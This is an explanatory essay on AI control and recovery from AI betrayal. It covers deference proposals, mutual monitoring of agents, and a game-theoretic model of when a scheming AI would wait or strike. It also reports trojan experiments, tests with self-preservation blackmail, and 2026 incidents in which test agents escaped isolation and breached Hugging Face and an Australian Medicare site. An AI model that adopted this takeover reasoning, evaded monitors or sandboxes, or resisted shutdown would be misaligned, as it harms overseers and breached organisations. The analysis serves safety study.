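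Having the agents police one another is the option with the clearest way back to human control. Clymer would arrange the monitors so that agents could cause harm only if several misbehaved at almost the same time. If only one stops doing its job, the others raise an alarm. The agents also keep testing these safeguards, and each test has to show that the next will be reliable. When a test fails, the developers pause the work until they have another plan. Clymer takes some hope from the case of Nicolae Ceaușescu, the Romanian dictator who held power for years because the many people who hated him couldn't coordinate. But he notes that AI agents might coordinate better, since similar agents can predict which of the others would report them. He would use mutual policing as a second layer of protection behind alignment. Recovery requires the alarm to go off while the developers can still enforce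 a pause.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, replied to the post with a more basic objection. He asked how people who can't tell good arguments about alignment from bad ones could train an AI to give them good ones. Ordinary training rewards whatever the judges like, including bad arguments they mistake for good ones. Clymer answered with a chain of AI systems that imitate a careful researcher. A system that can do three months' work builds one that can do six, then twelve, and so on for decades. Because each step is small, he thinks the main danger is a successor that only pretends to be aligned, and that developers have a realistic chance of detecting or preventing this.

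In the same exchange, Clymer agreed that people couldn't control the systems at the end of the chain, which would be fully capable of doing something other than their task. People would instead rely on trust carried over from one system to the next. If that trust were misplaced at any step, they would have no separate way to correct the error further along.

Another commenter doubted that developers could get even the first step right by trial and error. When they train against signs of scheming and the signs disappear, they mostly can't tell whether the scheming is gone or just harder to see. Clymer agreed that this needs great care. He suggested using one detection method in training and a separate one to check the result. That helps as long as the training doesn't also teach the system to fool the second method.

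### Automating research without handing it over

In the same year, Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* distinguished two steps that plans for deference can easily treat as one. The first is to build an AI that can safely do every kind of thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Carlsmith calls this an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term he takes from the AI researcher Jan Leike. The second step is hand-off, when people no longer play a meaningful part in keeping that research safe or good. Developers can take the first step without the second, since the AI could do all the research while people evaluate the results as they arrive and step in only when they see a problem.

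He thinks an alignment MVP is a better goal than aligning a superintelligence with human work alone. It should be no harder to build, and it could then help with the remaining alignment work. But people would need to be able to evaluate its research, and either rule out scheming or get good work from a schemer, which he finds "quite scary". They would also have to provide enough time, data, staff and computing power.

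Evaluation is difficult because judging a piece of work often depends on knowing who produced it. Carlsmith gives the example of a detective who believes a suspect's alibi partly because few people could invent such a detailed and consistent story. A superintelligent suspect could do so easily. Similarly, a review that catches accidental bugs in a program may miss bugs that the programmer meant to hide. People who plan to step in only when they see a problem are relying on being able to see it.

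Carlsmith expects developers to find experiments easier to evaluate than conceptual work, which people can assess only by thinking about it. He would automate experimental research first and use it to improve evaluation methods. This order also makes recovery easier, because an experiment that gives a false result can often be rerun before anyone relies heavily on it.

He doesn't think that success in other fields would settle the matter. If a flawed evaluation ruins a training run meant to make AI more capable, the company loses time and money and tries again, but there may be no second attempt if the evaluation hides a flaw in a safety case. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong version went further and thought that capability research might simply be easier to automate, however hard people work on automating alignment research. The commenter reasoned that capability research can always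 recover from a failure and its results eventually show up in hard measures such as revenue, while alignment depends on fallible human judgement. "Always" goes too far, since a capability experiment could itself produce a system that takes over, but researchers do learn from ordinary failures differently in the two fields.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that a second attempt may be impossible even if no AI has betrayed anyone. Alignment research contains many tasks without clear criteria for success, so research agents that aren't scheming could still produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment, leading developers to release a misaligned system by mistake. The paper counts an agent as scheming only if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective, which excludes an agent that sometimes games its tests. Developers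 could therefore correctly conclude that their agents aren't scheming and still be unable to trust what the agents tell them about the next system.

The proposals differ in what people need to establish first and in how they might regain control.

| Proposal | Needed before people step back | Who corrects errors afterwards | How people could regain control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, full deference | AI that isn't scheming, and ideally matches top experts in safety research and judgement | Mainly the AI systems | They ask, and a corrigible AI agrees |
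| Clymer, passing the buck | AI that is more capable and trustworthy than the people it replaces | AI agents checking one another | They pause the work after an alarm |
| Carlsmith, alignment MVP | Safe research at expert level that people can evaluate; no hand-off required | People and AI systems together | They step in when they see a problem |

### The case for deferring anyway

People may not be able to keep the control they have. Greenblatt expects developers who check everything to fall further behind those who don't, and expects control to stop working once AI systems are capable enough. Developers would then either choose to defer to AI systems or drift into it. Clymer imagines a researcher whose agents complete 10,000 four-hour tasks a day, as much work as 5,000 people do in eight-hour days. The researcher still has to press "approve" on some decisions but can't follow the work,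 and wouldn't know if the agents were faking their safety results. By Clymer's definition, the company has already "passed the buck" to its AI agents.

Human oversight also has dangers. Clymer mentions overseers who leak secrets, corrupt the training data, conspire with an AI, or make mistakes that lead their colleagues to take alarms less seriously. Meanwhile, other people's AI systems may become misaligned, terrorists may misuse them, and a hostile state may catch up. Aligned AI systems might deal with these threats much faster than people could.

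Greenblatt would therefore compare the benefit of more human preparation with the benefit of giving the AI systems more time. Suppose a handover today has an 80% chance of success, and another month of work would raise it to 88%. If there is a 5% chance that a rival causes a disaster during that month, the chance of success after waiting is 0.95 × 88%, or about 84%, so the developer should wait. If the chance of disaster is 15%, the chance of success after waiting is only about 75%, so the developer should hand over now. Greenblatt thinks that if very little time is left, it could even make sense to defer to AI systems that are probably scheming, as a last resort.

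This reasoning is sound if the estimates are, but it is easy to abuse. Each of several developers could decide that its rivals are less careful and defer to its AI systems early to stay ahead of them, giving the others more reason to hurry. The company deciding might also be the wrong judge of the risk. Greenblatt imagines leaders who would prefer a 90% chance of building superintelligence themselves, with a 30% chance of an AI takeover, to a 20% chance of building it themselves with no takeover risk.

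### The case for keeping it reversible

If people can undo some bad handovers, they don't need to be as sure that the first one will succeed. In the example with an 80% chance of success, if people notice and reverse half of the failures, then try once more with the same odds, their overall chance of success rises to 80% + 10% × 80% = 88%. That is the same gain as from the extra month. But this helps only with failures that people can detect and survive. If every failure comes from an AI system that schemes successfully, the chance stays at 80%.

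Greenblatt similarly wouldn't delay deference much over failures that people or the AI systems would be sure to notice and that wouldn't do serious harm. Instead, people and AI systems could work in parallel for a time and compare results. That leaves time to prepare for the failures that nobody could reverse.

Testing can't replace reversibility, because the most important tasks must not go wrong even once. Greenblatt thinks developers could run trial projects lasting perhaps a fifth as long as the real work, but they couldn't safely use a trial to find out what an AI does when it has the chance to build a more powerful AI or influence a government. Mentor-based guarantees can't replace reversibility either, since nobody can demonstrate these tasks.

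To keep a handover reversible, people would have to go on employing researchers who understand the systems, control the hardware themselves, and maintain an older system they trust, even while newer systems do better work without human help. Competition makes all of this harder to sustain. Deference also makes a handover harder to reverse, even if nobody intends it to, because people who no longer do the research gradually lose the ability to judge it. A handover that people could have reversed in the first month may be permanent by the twelfth, even if the AI has done nothing wrong.

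## Whether an AI would wait until recovery is impossible

If people can reverse a handover in its first month but not in its twelfth, an AI system that intends to betray them has a reason to wait until the twelfth. Ordinary mistakes aren't timed this way, because they happen when a system encounters something it can't handle, whether or not people can repair the damage.

Suppose the ministry consults its adviser for 100 rounds, and in five of them the officials couldn't recover from a bad decision, perhaps because engineers are replacing the backup system. If a mistake is equally likely in every round, the officials can recover from it 95% of the time. But an adviser that wants to seize the networks, and knows which five rounds these are, will act in one of them, when the officials can't recover.

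The selection argument is that a strategic system chooses when to turn against people, so deliberate betrayals should cluster where recovery is least likely. A long record of recovering from ordinary errors is therefore only weak evidence that people would recover from a betrayal. It still has some value, since staff who have restored their networks after ten accidents could probably restore them after a clumsy attack too. Evidence from past betrayals is also biased, because people can study only the ones they survived. Those will tend to come from systems that misjudged their chances or couldn't wait.

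### When waiting pays

A small model shows what the choice depends on. Let success, meaning a takeover that people can't reverse, be worth 1 to the AI, and let failure or replacement be worth 0. The AI's chance of success is 0.3 if it strikes now and 0.6 if it strikes later, but there is a probability h that its developers replace it first. Waiting is therefore worth

0.6(1 − h).

If h is 0.2, waiting is worth 0.48 and striking now is worth 0.3, so the AI keeps cooperating. If h is 0.6, waiting is worth only 0.24, so the AI strikes now, with a 70% chance of failing. It switches from waiting to striking at h = 0.5.

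| h | Value of waiting | Choice | Takeover succeeds | Takeover fails | Replaced before it strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.48 | Wait | 48% | 32% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | Wait | 36% | 24% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | Strike now | 30% | 70% | 0% |

Replacing systems more often lowers the chance of a successful takeover only up to a point. The chance falls from 48% at h = 0.2 to 30% at h = 0.5. Above 0.5, the AI strikes at once and the chance stays at 30%, so developers can lower it further only by making an immediate strike less likely to succeed. However, people are much more likely to witness a failed takeover once the AI stops waiting. At h = 0.4 they witness one 24% of the time, and in another 40% of cases they retire a treacherous system without learning that it was treacherous. At h = 0.6 they witness a failed takeover 70% of the time.

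The model leaves out a good deal, including the option of cooperating permanently. If that option were worth 0.5 to the AI, perhaps because its developers pay it as Clymer suggests, the AI wouldn't strike at any h in the table. The model also assigns replacement a value of 0, but an AI that expects its successor to have similar goals might value replacement at 0.3. Waiting at h = 0.6 would then be worth 0.24 + 0.18 = 0.42, so the AI would wait instead of striking.

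The model also has only two dates, and the AI's chances are better on the later one, though defences might actually improve faster than the AI does. An AI that does harm through many small steps doesn't need to pick a moment. The model also treats all failures alike, but a failed takeover could still kill many people and permanently lower V, the value of the best future open to the survivors.

### Types of decisive strategic advantage

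Yudkowsky argues that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", meaning the first time that a failure would kill everyone and leave nobody to learn from it. Carlsmith defines the phrase more precisely as the first time an AI has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could disempower humanity if it tried. Before that point, people may be safe because the AI would fail, but afterwards they are safe only if it chooses not to try.

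People may not notice when this point arrives, and getting past it once doesn't end the danger, because the next system may have the same opportunity. There may not be a sharp point, only a series of systems, each more likely to succeed than the last. Carlsmith also notes that a critical try doesn't always require great skill, because it will go well if ordinary training happens not to produce schemers, even though nobody could be sure of that beforehand.

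He distinguishes four types of decisive strategic advantage, which differ in how many AI agents have to turn and how closely together.

| Type | What a takeover requires | How people might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One agent tries, without help from other AI agents | Keep the rest of the world strong relative to every single agent |
| Coordination | Several agents try together and are able to coordinate | Rely less on AI agents to restrain one another, and prevent them from coordinating |
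| Short-term correlation | Several agents seek power within a short period, with or without coordination | Hardest to avoid, since preventing coordination isn't enough |
| Long-term correlation | Several agents seek power over a longer period, with or without coordination | Notice and correct each attempt before the next |

Carlsmith thinks that people have a plausible chance of never letting a single agent gain a unilateral advantage, and that they should work towards this. Power would have to stay widely distributed, and defensive technology would have to keep improving. Many copies of one system don't count as distributed power, because he treats copies that share goals and an origin as a single agent. If the ministry runs a thousand copies of its adviser, they may all be on the same side.

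Carlsmith thinks a coordination advantage is harder to avoid. At some point, people may be able to restrain one powerful agent only with the help of others, and those agents together could then overpower everyone else. They would still need to coordinate, which may be difficult if people monitor all their communications. He considers such monitoring a neglected defence against systems that are only somewhat superhuman, but doubts that it would hold against much more capable ones.

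Recovery depends most on the time between attempts. If people need three months to regain full control after one agent's attempt, then attempts six months apart are separate rounds, and people can correct errors between them as they ordinarily would. Attempts three days apart are in effect a single round, even if the agents have never communicated.

A commenter on Carlsmith's analysis thought that people were more likely to lose control before any AI had a decisive advantage, because keeping people meaningfully in charge becomes a disadvantage as AI grows more capable. AI agents might gain a decisive advantage only because people had already lost control. In that case, people would lose the means of recovery through their own decisions, and an AI that later wanted to betray them would already have the opportunity.

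### Before and after an AI can take over

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describe the problem as a gap between Before, when an AI is not yet powerful enough to kill its developers, and After, when it is. Developers have to align the AI Before, and the alignment must hold After, in conditions they could never safely test. They imagine someone who wants to make his colleague Bob dictator of a country and first tries him out as mock dictator of a town. The townspeople can still beat Bob up and deny him the job, so his good behaviour is poor evidence of what he would do with an army.

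Developers might instead read the AI's internal states or give it a convincing fake opportunity to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that these methods rely on a theory of how the AI thinks and how its thinking will change as it becomes more capable. They argue that the first real test of that theory comes when the AI can actually take over.

*The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) introduction to extinction risk from AI, says that many alignment problems don't naturally appear in systems too weak to be dangerous. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, also from MIRI, write that humanity could probably survive the wars, engineered diseases and economic upheaval that AI might bring. But they expect much harder alignment problems to appear only in systems so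 capable that people couldn't recover from a failure.

One critic accepts that Before and After differ but thinks they may be alike in the relevant respects. The critic's analogy is that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The critic considers the argument about Before and After too abstract to show that alignment is likely to fail in the move from one to the other.

The selection argument is correct that the AI's incentive changes. A schemer behaves well Before because a betrayal would fail, and it loses that reason After. But this matters only if the AI wanted to take over all along, or comes to want it as it grows more capable. Otherwise, it will behave the same way once it is able to take over. So the disagreement is partly about whether tests Before can reveal what an AI wants as well as what it does.

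An alignment researcher objected to the story of Bob on different grounds. The researcher expected developers to build many generations of Bobs and gradually give them more responsibility, starting with an intern's work, then a manager's, and perhaps later the running of a real town or province. The last Bob's betrayal would be a surprise only if every earlier Bob had hidden its intentions perfectly while still failing at other tasks. The researcher thought this highly unlikely and expected people to see increasingly large failures along the way. If things still ended badly, people would have had many chances to prevent it and missed them all.

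Others in the discussion replied that seeing failures may not be enough. Developers can improve their monitoring after each one, but they can't fully test it until an AI can really take over. One commenter described a cycle in which a company notices a problem, can't afford to stop using the model, and applies a fix that makes the problem rarer without removing it. The remaining misalignment is then harder to detect, and the company moves on to a more capable model.

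The waiting model suggests that the researcher's run of growing failures would appear if developers replaced each Bob quickly and the Bobs didn't trust their successors to share their goals, because some would then attempt a takeover early and badly. If each Bob were content to leave the takeover to a later one, a long series of real promotions could pass without incident.

### Why some betrayals may come early or fail

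Besides being replaced, an AI that waits risks a rival AI with different goals taking over first or improving people's defences. Suppose h is 0.2 and there is an independent 40% chance that a rival ends the opportunity. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.288, slightly less than the 0.3 from striking now. By the same logic, an AI that expects more capable systems to leave it with no chance later could find even a 10% chance of success worth taking.

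But rivalry can also make an early strike more dangerous. If one AI attacks and fails, the damage may give another AI a better opportunity to attack before people have recovered. This could create a short-term correlation advantage.

An AI may also misjudge its chances. It can't rehearse the overthrow of humanity, so it too faces a first critical try, against defences it may not know about. Suppose many systems each have a true chance of 0.3 of succeeding now, but a third of them estimate it at 0.1, a third at 0.3 and a third at 0.5. If h is 0.2 and they judge their later chances correctly, waiting is worth 0.48, so only the systems that overestimate their current chance will strike now, and they will fail 70% of the time. Developers can exploit such errors by staging opportunities that look real, so that a system reveals itself where it can do no harm.

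Some evidence suggests that AI systems don't always wait. In a reply to critics, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne mention a test in which a model plotted to replace a competing model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) with its own. They also cite a report that a version of Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail its supervisor to prevent a shutdown. Both were tests, and the behaviour was easy to recognise. MIRI warns that the first systems to plot against their evaluators will do it badly, leading some observers to conclude too soon that such behaviour is harmless.

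Early betrayals are therefore plausible, and people could learn a lot from them. Relying on them for information is unsafe, though, because in the model three in ten immediate strikes succeed and the first comes without warning.

### Whether postponing the first failure makes it worse

If early failures are easier to survive, safety measures that only postpone failure could do harm. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne develop this idea in *AI Safety* with the example of a rock climber who is certain to fall. She asks for chalk when she is four feet above the ground. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so if she gets it, she might die instead of breaking a few bones.

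Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly occur. They suggest defining a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the world to be.
3. The expected power of AI at its first failure is higher with safety measures than without them.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things go worse.

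It follows that people shouldn't provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, because apparently sound reasoning leads to a highly implausible conclusion. They don't extend the reasoning to measures such as sterilising surgical instruments, which doesn't make the instruments more dangerous over time.

Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. Optimists deny that failure is certain, because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. They answer that every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety requires much finer control than causing damage does. Even if AI increases safety and danger equally, the balance between them will fluctuate, and a brief lapse late in the process could be disastrous.

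Repairing damage is usually harder than causing it, which is a problem for mitigators, who accept that AI will fail but hope to limit the damage. Anyone can make a ripple in a pond by throwing a stone, but cancelling the ripple takes great precision, and deaths can't be reversed at all. Mitigation may also make the timing of failures more variable, and the extra harm from late failures could outweigh the benefit of early ones.

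Holists think the first failure gets too much weight in the argument. One version of their objection is that people learn more from a serious failure than from a slight one, as a climber might from a broken ankle. Cappelen and colleagues respond that the same reasoning applies to each later climb, so learning doesn't justify using chalk. Another version uses the example of a terrorist who will attack a village, a town and a city. Saving the village makes the first successful attack larger but still saves 2,000 people. Cappelen and colleagues concede that such cases need careful weighing, but say that nobody can be sure an AI catastrophe is coming whatever people do.

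The argument depends largely on its first premise. Suppose that an early failure would cost 10% of all value, a later one would cost everything that remains, and a safety measure prevents only the early one. With the measure, the later failure has a 50% chance of happening, so the expected loss is 50%. Without it, people suffer the early failure. If they learn enough from it to cut the chance of the later one to 20%, the expected loss is 10% + 0.2 × 90% = 28%. If they learn nothing, the expected loss is 55%. But if the measure also halves the chance of the later failure, the expected loss is 25%, lower than in any of the other cases. The argument therefore applies only to measures that merely postpone failure, and only if people can recover from the early failure and learn from it.

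The advice is even riskier if the system is treacherous. In the waiting model with h = 0.2, developers could provoke the AI to strike early by weakening their defences until its present chance of success rose from 30% to 50%. This would slightly raise the chance of a takeover, which was 48% if the AI waited. Replacing the AI more often would also make it strike earlier, but without making the strike more likely to succeed.

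### Degrees of loss of control

Whether a failed betrayal counts as a loss of control depends on the definition. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, looked for an agreed definition and found none. They concentrated on two that many experts had helped to write. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, in its 2025 wording, requires that AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". If a coding system wiped a production database despite instructions not to change anything, but people could easily regain control, the incident might meet the European definition but not the stricter one.

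To cover both kinds of case, Stix and colleagues grade events by severity and persistence. Severity reflects how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence reflects how hard it is to stop the AI from doing further harm and to interrupt the harm already under way. The result is three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain. The upper limit is about $1.4 billion in economic damage, adapted from a threshold in a US government assessment of national risks.
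- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain, but people can do it, perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is as severe and permanent as possible, as when humanity becomes extinct.

Persistence in this sense depends more on whether people can stop the harm than on whether they can recover from it. Stix and colleagues compare interrupting the harm to stopping a row of dominoes partway through its fall, without standing the fallen ones back up. Even a pathogen that kills a billion people therefore scores low on persistence if developers quickly shut down the AI and stop the spread.

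The scale also works poorly for losses that are permanent but haven't yet done much damage. Stix and colleagues extracted 40 scenarios of loss of control from 130 works. Only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage, and four of those ended in extinction. Because the scenarios contained little detail about persistence, they used the same damage estimate for both scales, so a case can't score high on one and low on the other. The ministry's adviser in round 80 would be such a case, because it has already made itself unstoppable but hasn't yet done any damage.

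Another of their concepts fits that adviser better. A society is in a "state of vulnerability" when AI systems have, or could acquire, enough resources, permissions and capabilities to cause a loss of control once something triggers it, such as misalignment or a malfunction. Stix and colleagues think society will probably reach this state, and would then have to prevent a trigger indefinitely through monitoring, restrictions and emergency plans. How bad the state is depends on whether people can still withdraw the permissions.

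### Four ways humanity might survive

Other philosophers ask what would have to happen for people to survive. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, examines an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. In each of the paper's four "survival stories", one of these premises is false.

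- In a technical plateau, scientific barriers keep AI from becoming powerful enough.
- In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- In alignment, extremely powerful AI systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- In oversight, people can reliably detect and disable any system that aims to destroy them.

Humanity counts as surviving here even if AI systems rule the world, as long as people keep a good deal of autonomy in their own lives. Some of the survivors in these stories could therefore never correct the systems that govern them. Extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and the loss of meaningful choice do not count as survival.

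Cappelen and colleagues treat the stories as layers of protection, any one of which is enough. If each had an independent 50% chance of failing, all four would fail only about 6% of the time. But the layers may share weaknesses, and a treacherous AI would look for them. For instance, pretending to be aligned both defeats alignment and weakens oversight.

Oversight also has to keep working for a few thousand years, the period of survival the paper covers, and even a small yearly risk compounds over that time. Successful oversight also creates a danger, because researchers will keep building more powerful systems as long as the existing ones seem safe.

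A failed betrayal or other accident could lead to the cultural plateau by convincing governments that AI is too dangerous and giving them a common reason to ban it. Cappelen and colleagues think the accident would have to be large, clearly the fault of an AI system, and hard for developers to fix by adjusting the system. Small accidents are likely, but those large enough to persuade governments are less so, and a very large one may leave too few people to enforce a ban. The *Hindenburg* disaster ended the development of airships, but a high death toll doesn't always lead to a ban, since cars are still legal and kill more than a million people a year.

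The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh doubts that accidents would give warning of every kind of risk. Some risks are decisive, like a nuclear war that a few people could start. Others accumulate, like those behind a financial crisis, in which banks become more fragile for years while each small failure still looks manageable. Accidents before the tipping point may then be too mild to prompt a ban, and the accident that reaches it may be too severe to recover from. She suggests testing how well whole systems withstand shocks, as central banks do with stress tests. She also argues that it may be immoral for regulators to relax safety rules in the hope of a useful accident. In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues say they favour using accidents, not causing them.

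They also accept a possible fifth story, proposed by the philosopher Leonard Dung, in which aligned AI systems restrain misaligned ones. If each superintelligent system has an even chance of being aligned, people have a 50% chance of surviving when there is only one. With many such systems, about half will be aligned, and people might survive with roughly half of the world's resources if the systems bargain instead of fighting. However, the systems might fight, the misaligned ones might be more capable, and destroying humanity might be easy even with aligned systems defending it.

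A ban becomes harder to achieve the longer people wait for an accident to justify it. As AI spreads through the economy and public life, people would lose more by removing it, and each year of development makes another year more likely. An AI's failed betrayal might lead to a ban in the early years but only to repairs later, because people could no longer do without the systems that had turned on them.

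## What observed recoveries show

People have recovered from plagues, wars and break-ins by AI agents, but have never had to recover from an AI system that tried to take power. The evidence on recovery therefore comes from small experiments, the break-ins of 2026, and disasters unrelated to AI. Its value depends largely on whether anyone or anything tried to prevent recovery.

### Experiments on repair and betrayal

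An AI agent may be able to repair harm it has caused. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that installs a routine update from a vendor's server. Attackers have taken over the server, and the update lets them use the computer to attack others. Each step looks safe when the agent takes it. To recover, the agent can disconnect the computer, restore a backup, or wipe the disk and change every password.

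Li and colleagues treat the repair as a path from a harmful state to a safe one. A classifier labels each state of the computer as harmful or safe. The agent starts in a harmful state, and its actions lead to a sequence of states, τ. The best policy maximises

E[R(τ)], provided that the last state in τ is safe,

where R scores how well the repair matches what people want.

This definition avoids two difficulties. It assumes the classifier always recognises harm, so nobody has to discover it. It also counts a state as safe once the agent has repaired as much of the harm as possible, however little that is. A computer that has lost the only copy of a valuable file can therefore be "safe", even though V, the value of the best future people can still bring about, has fallen permanently.

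To find out what people want from a repair, Li and colleagues had a language model write 775 scenarios. They asked 20 people with programming skills to compare repair plans, and derived eight criteria from the answers, including speed, thoroughness and avoiding new harm. In a larger study, 230 people judged 1,130 pairs of plans. They tended to prefer quick, narrowly targeted repairs to thorough ones, but often disagreed with each other. On the 130 pairs that two people judged, Cohen's κ was 0.15, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

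The agents then faced 50 tasks on a virtual computer, involving problems such as leaked data, lost files and malicious programs, with a limit of 15 or 50 steps. The base agent was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two improved versions generated ten plans and had a second model choose one. In one version the second model followed the written criteria, and in the other it was trained on the human judgments. Compared with the base agent, people preferred the version with the trained model 67% of the time and the version with the written criteria 61% of the time. On a rating scale like the one used in chess, the two versions led the base agent by 120 and 75 points.

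These scores measure which repair people preferred, not how much damage the agents undid. In one task, an agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee information in a public channel. It deletes the message and posts the file in the right channel, but it can't make anyone forget what they read. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some harm is irreversible. Their experiment is also far from the premise because the agent that caused the harm tries its best to repair it, which a treacherous system would not do.

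The TrojAI programme, run by a research agency of the US intelligence services, studied something closer to betrayal. It mainly examined trojans, which are hidden behaviours that someone plants in an AI model and that appear only in response to a trigger. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), also describes attempts to produce a treacherous turn in small agents trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers built simple environments in which a signal or another agent represented the human observer, and they chose rewards that made a treacherous turn worthwhile, but no agent learned one on its own.

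But the researchers found it easy to plant similar behaviour by manipulating the training or having an agent imitate examples. In another of their experiments, a simple change to the rewards was enough. The agent crosses a grid to reach a green square while avoiding squares of lava. During training, if it sees five lava squares in the shape of a cross, the rewards reverse for the rest of the episode, so it gains by stepping into the cross. After training, the agent behaves normally until it sees a cross.

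The failure to produce a natural treacherous turn is only weak evidence about larger systems. MIRI expects many alignment problems not to appear in weak systems, so it would have predicted the same result as someone who thinks treacherous turns are unlikely in systems of any size.

Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody knows how to remove a trojan completely without damaging the model's normal performance, and that defenders can't be sure a repaired model is clean. They also consider traditional detection methods infeasible for large language models because these can receive too many different inputs. So even if people survive a betrayal and keep control of the hardware, retraining may not correct the system, and they may have to replace it. The programme's experiments don't test survival, because researchers can start a new episode after an agent walks into the lava.

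### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It ran them as agents in a closed environment, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full abilities. Some of the agents found a way onto the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected many passwords and keys. They went from running code on one server to having administrator access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. The damage to customers was small. The security expert Schneier (2026) reports in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets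 that seemed connected with the tests.

Hugging Face itself noticed the attack, with the help of a language model that sorts security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company had closed the route the attacker used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. The company found no tampering with public models or datasets. AI also helped it analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack data because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face used a model on its own computers instead, so its recovery depended partly on having another AI system available.

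OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents, three of them before the attack.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules | The activity continued |
| 27 June | An alert about agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | Signs that agents had gained administrator control of a server that supplied software packages | Staff took it offline and rebuilt it; tests resumed on 7 July |
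| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity | Staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the attack. OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

In early July, OpenAI found a fault, corrected it and resumed operations. The rebuilt server came online early on 6 July with the agents' old route to the internet blocked. Less than 47 hours later, agents had found another. OpenAI had repaired the software, but its agents were still inclined to look for a way out, and the managers running the incident response didn't yet understand how much the agents were communicating.

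OpenAI discovered its role in the attack almost by accident. On 17 July, after reading Hugging Face's disclosure, it asked the company, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. Three days later, while investigating the alert of 19 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to cancel them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

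This depended on the victim noticing the attack, publishing a report and being willing to share information. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Schneier says the same attack would have become an international crisis if the model had belonged to a Chinese company. The two companies might then have taken much longer to compare their evidence.

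Stopping the agents took longer than finding them. In the five and a half hours between the 19 July alert and the first shutdowns, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and gained full control of one of the underlying machines. Agents had also created 22 administrator accounts and used 311 repositories to exchange messages. Staff had removed the accounts and disabled the repositories by early on 20 July. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved on 25 July, but found another version from the same family on 29 July and shut it down.

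Some of the damage also outlasted the agents that caused it. On 19 July, agents running a different model found a key and code that earlier agents had left on the package server, and used them to regain administrator access. Buhl and colleagues had listed such leftovers among the things that could defeat their safety case. OpenAI's environment was supposed to be isolated, like the offline datacentre in their sketch, but the agents got out through the server that provided them with software.

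### Breaches that took months to come to light

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending for an internal test broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government agency. It then found a way to run its own instructions on the Medicare server, where it read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, deleted anything or set up lasting access.

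OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August in a review of billions of past agent runs, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). It notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to checking the facts, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

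The government lost more time. OpenAI had emailed a public mailbox for security tips, and staff didn't see the message for almost 36 hours. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay, but said investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

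On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside organisations during tests, in incidents dating back to April, so the public learned of the earliest breach at least 91 days after it happened. OpenAI has also described incidents at companies that test its models, in which mistakes in setting up the test environment gave the models internet access.

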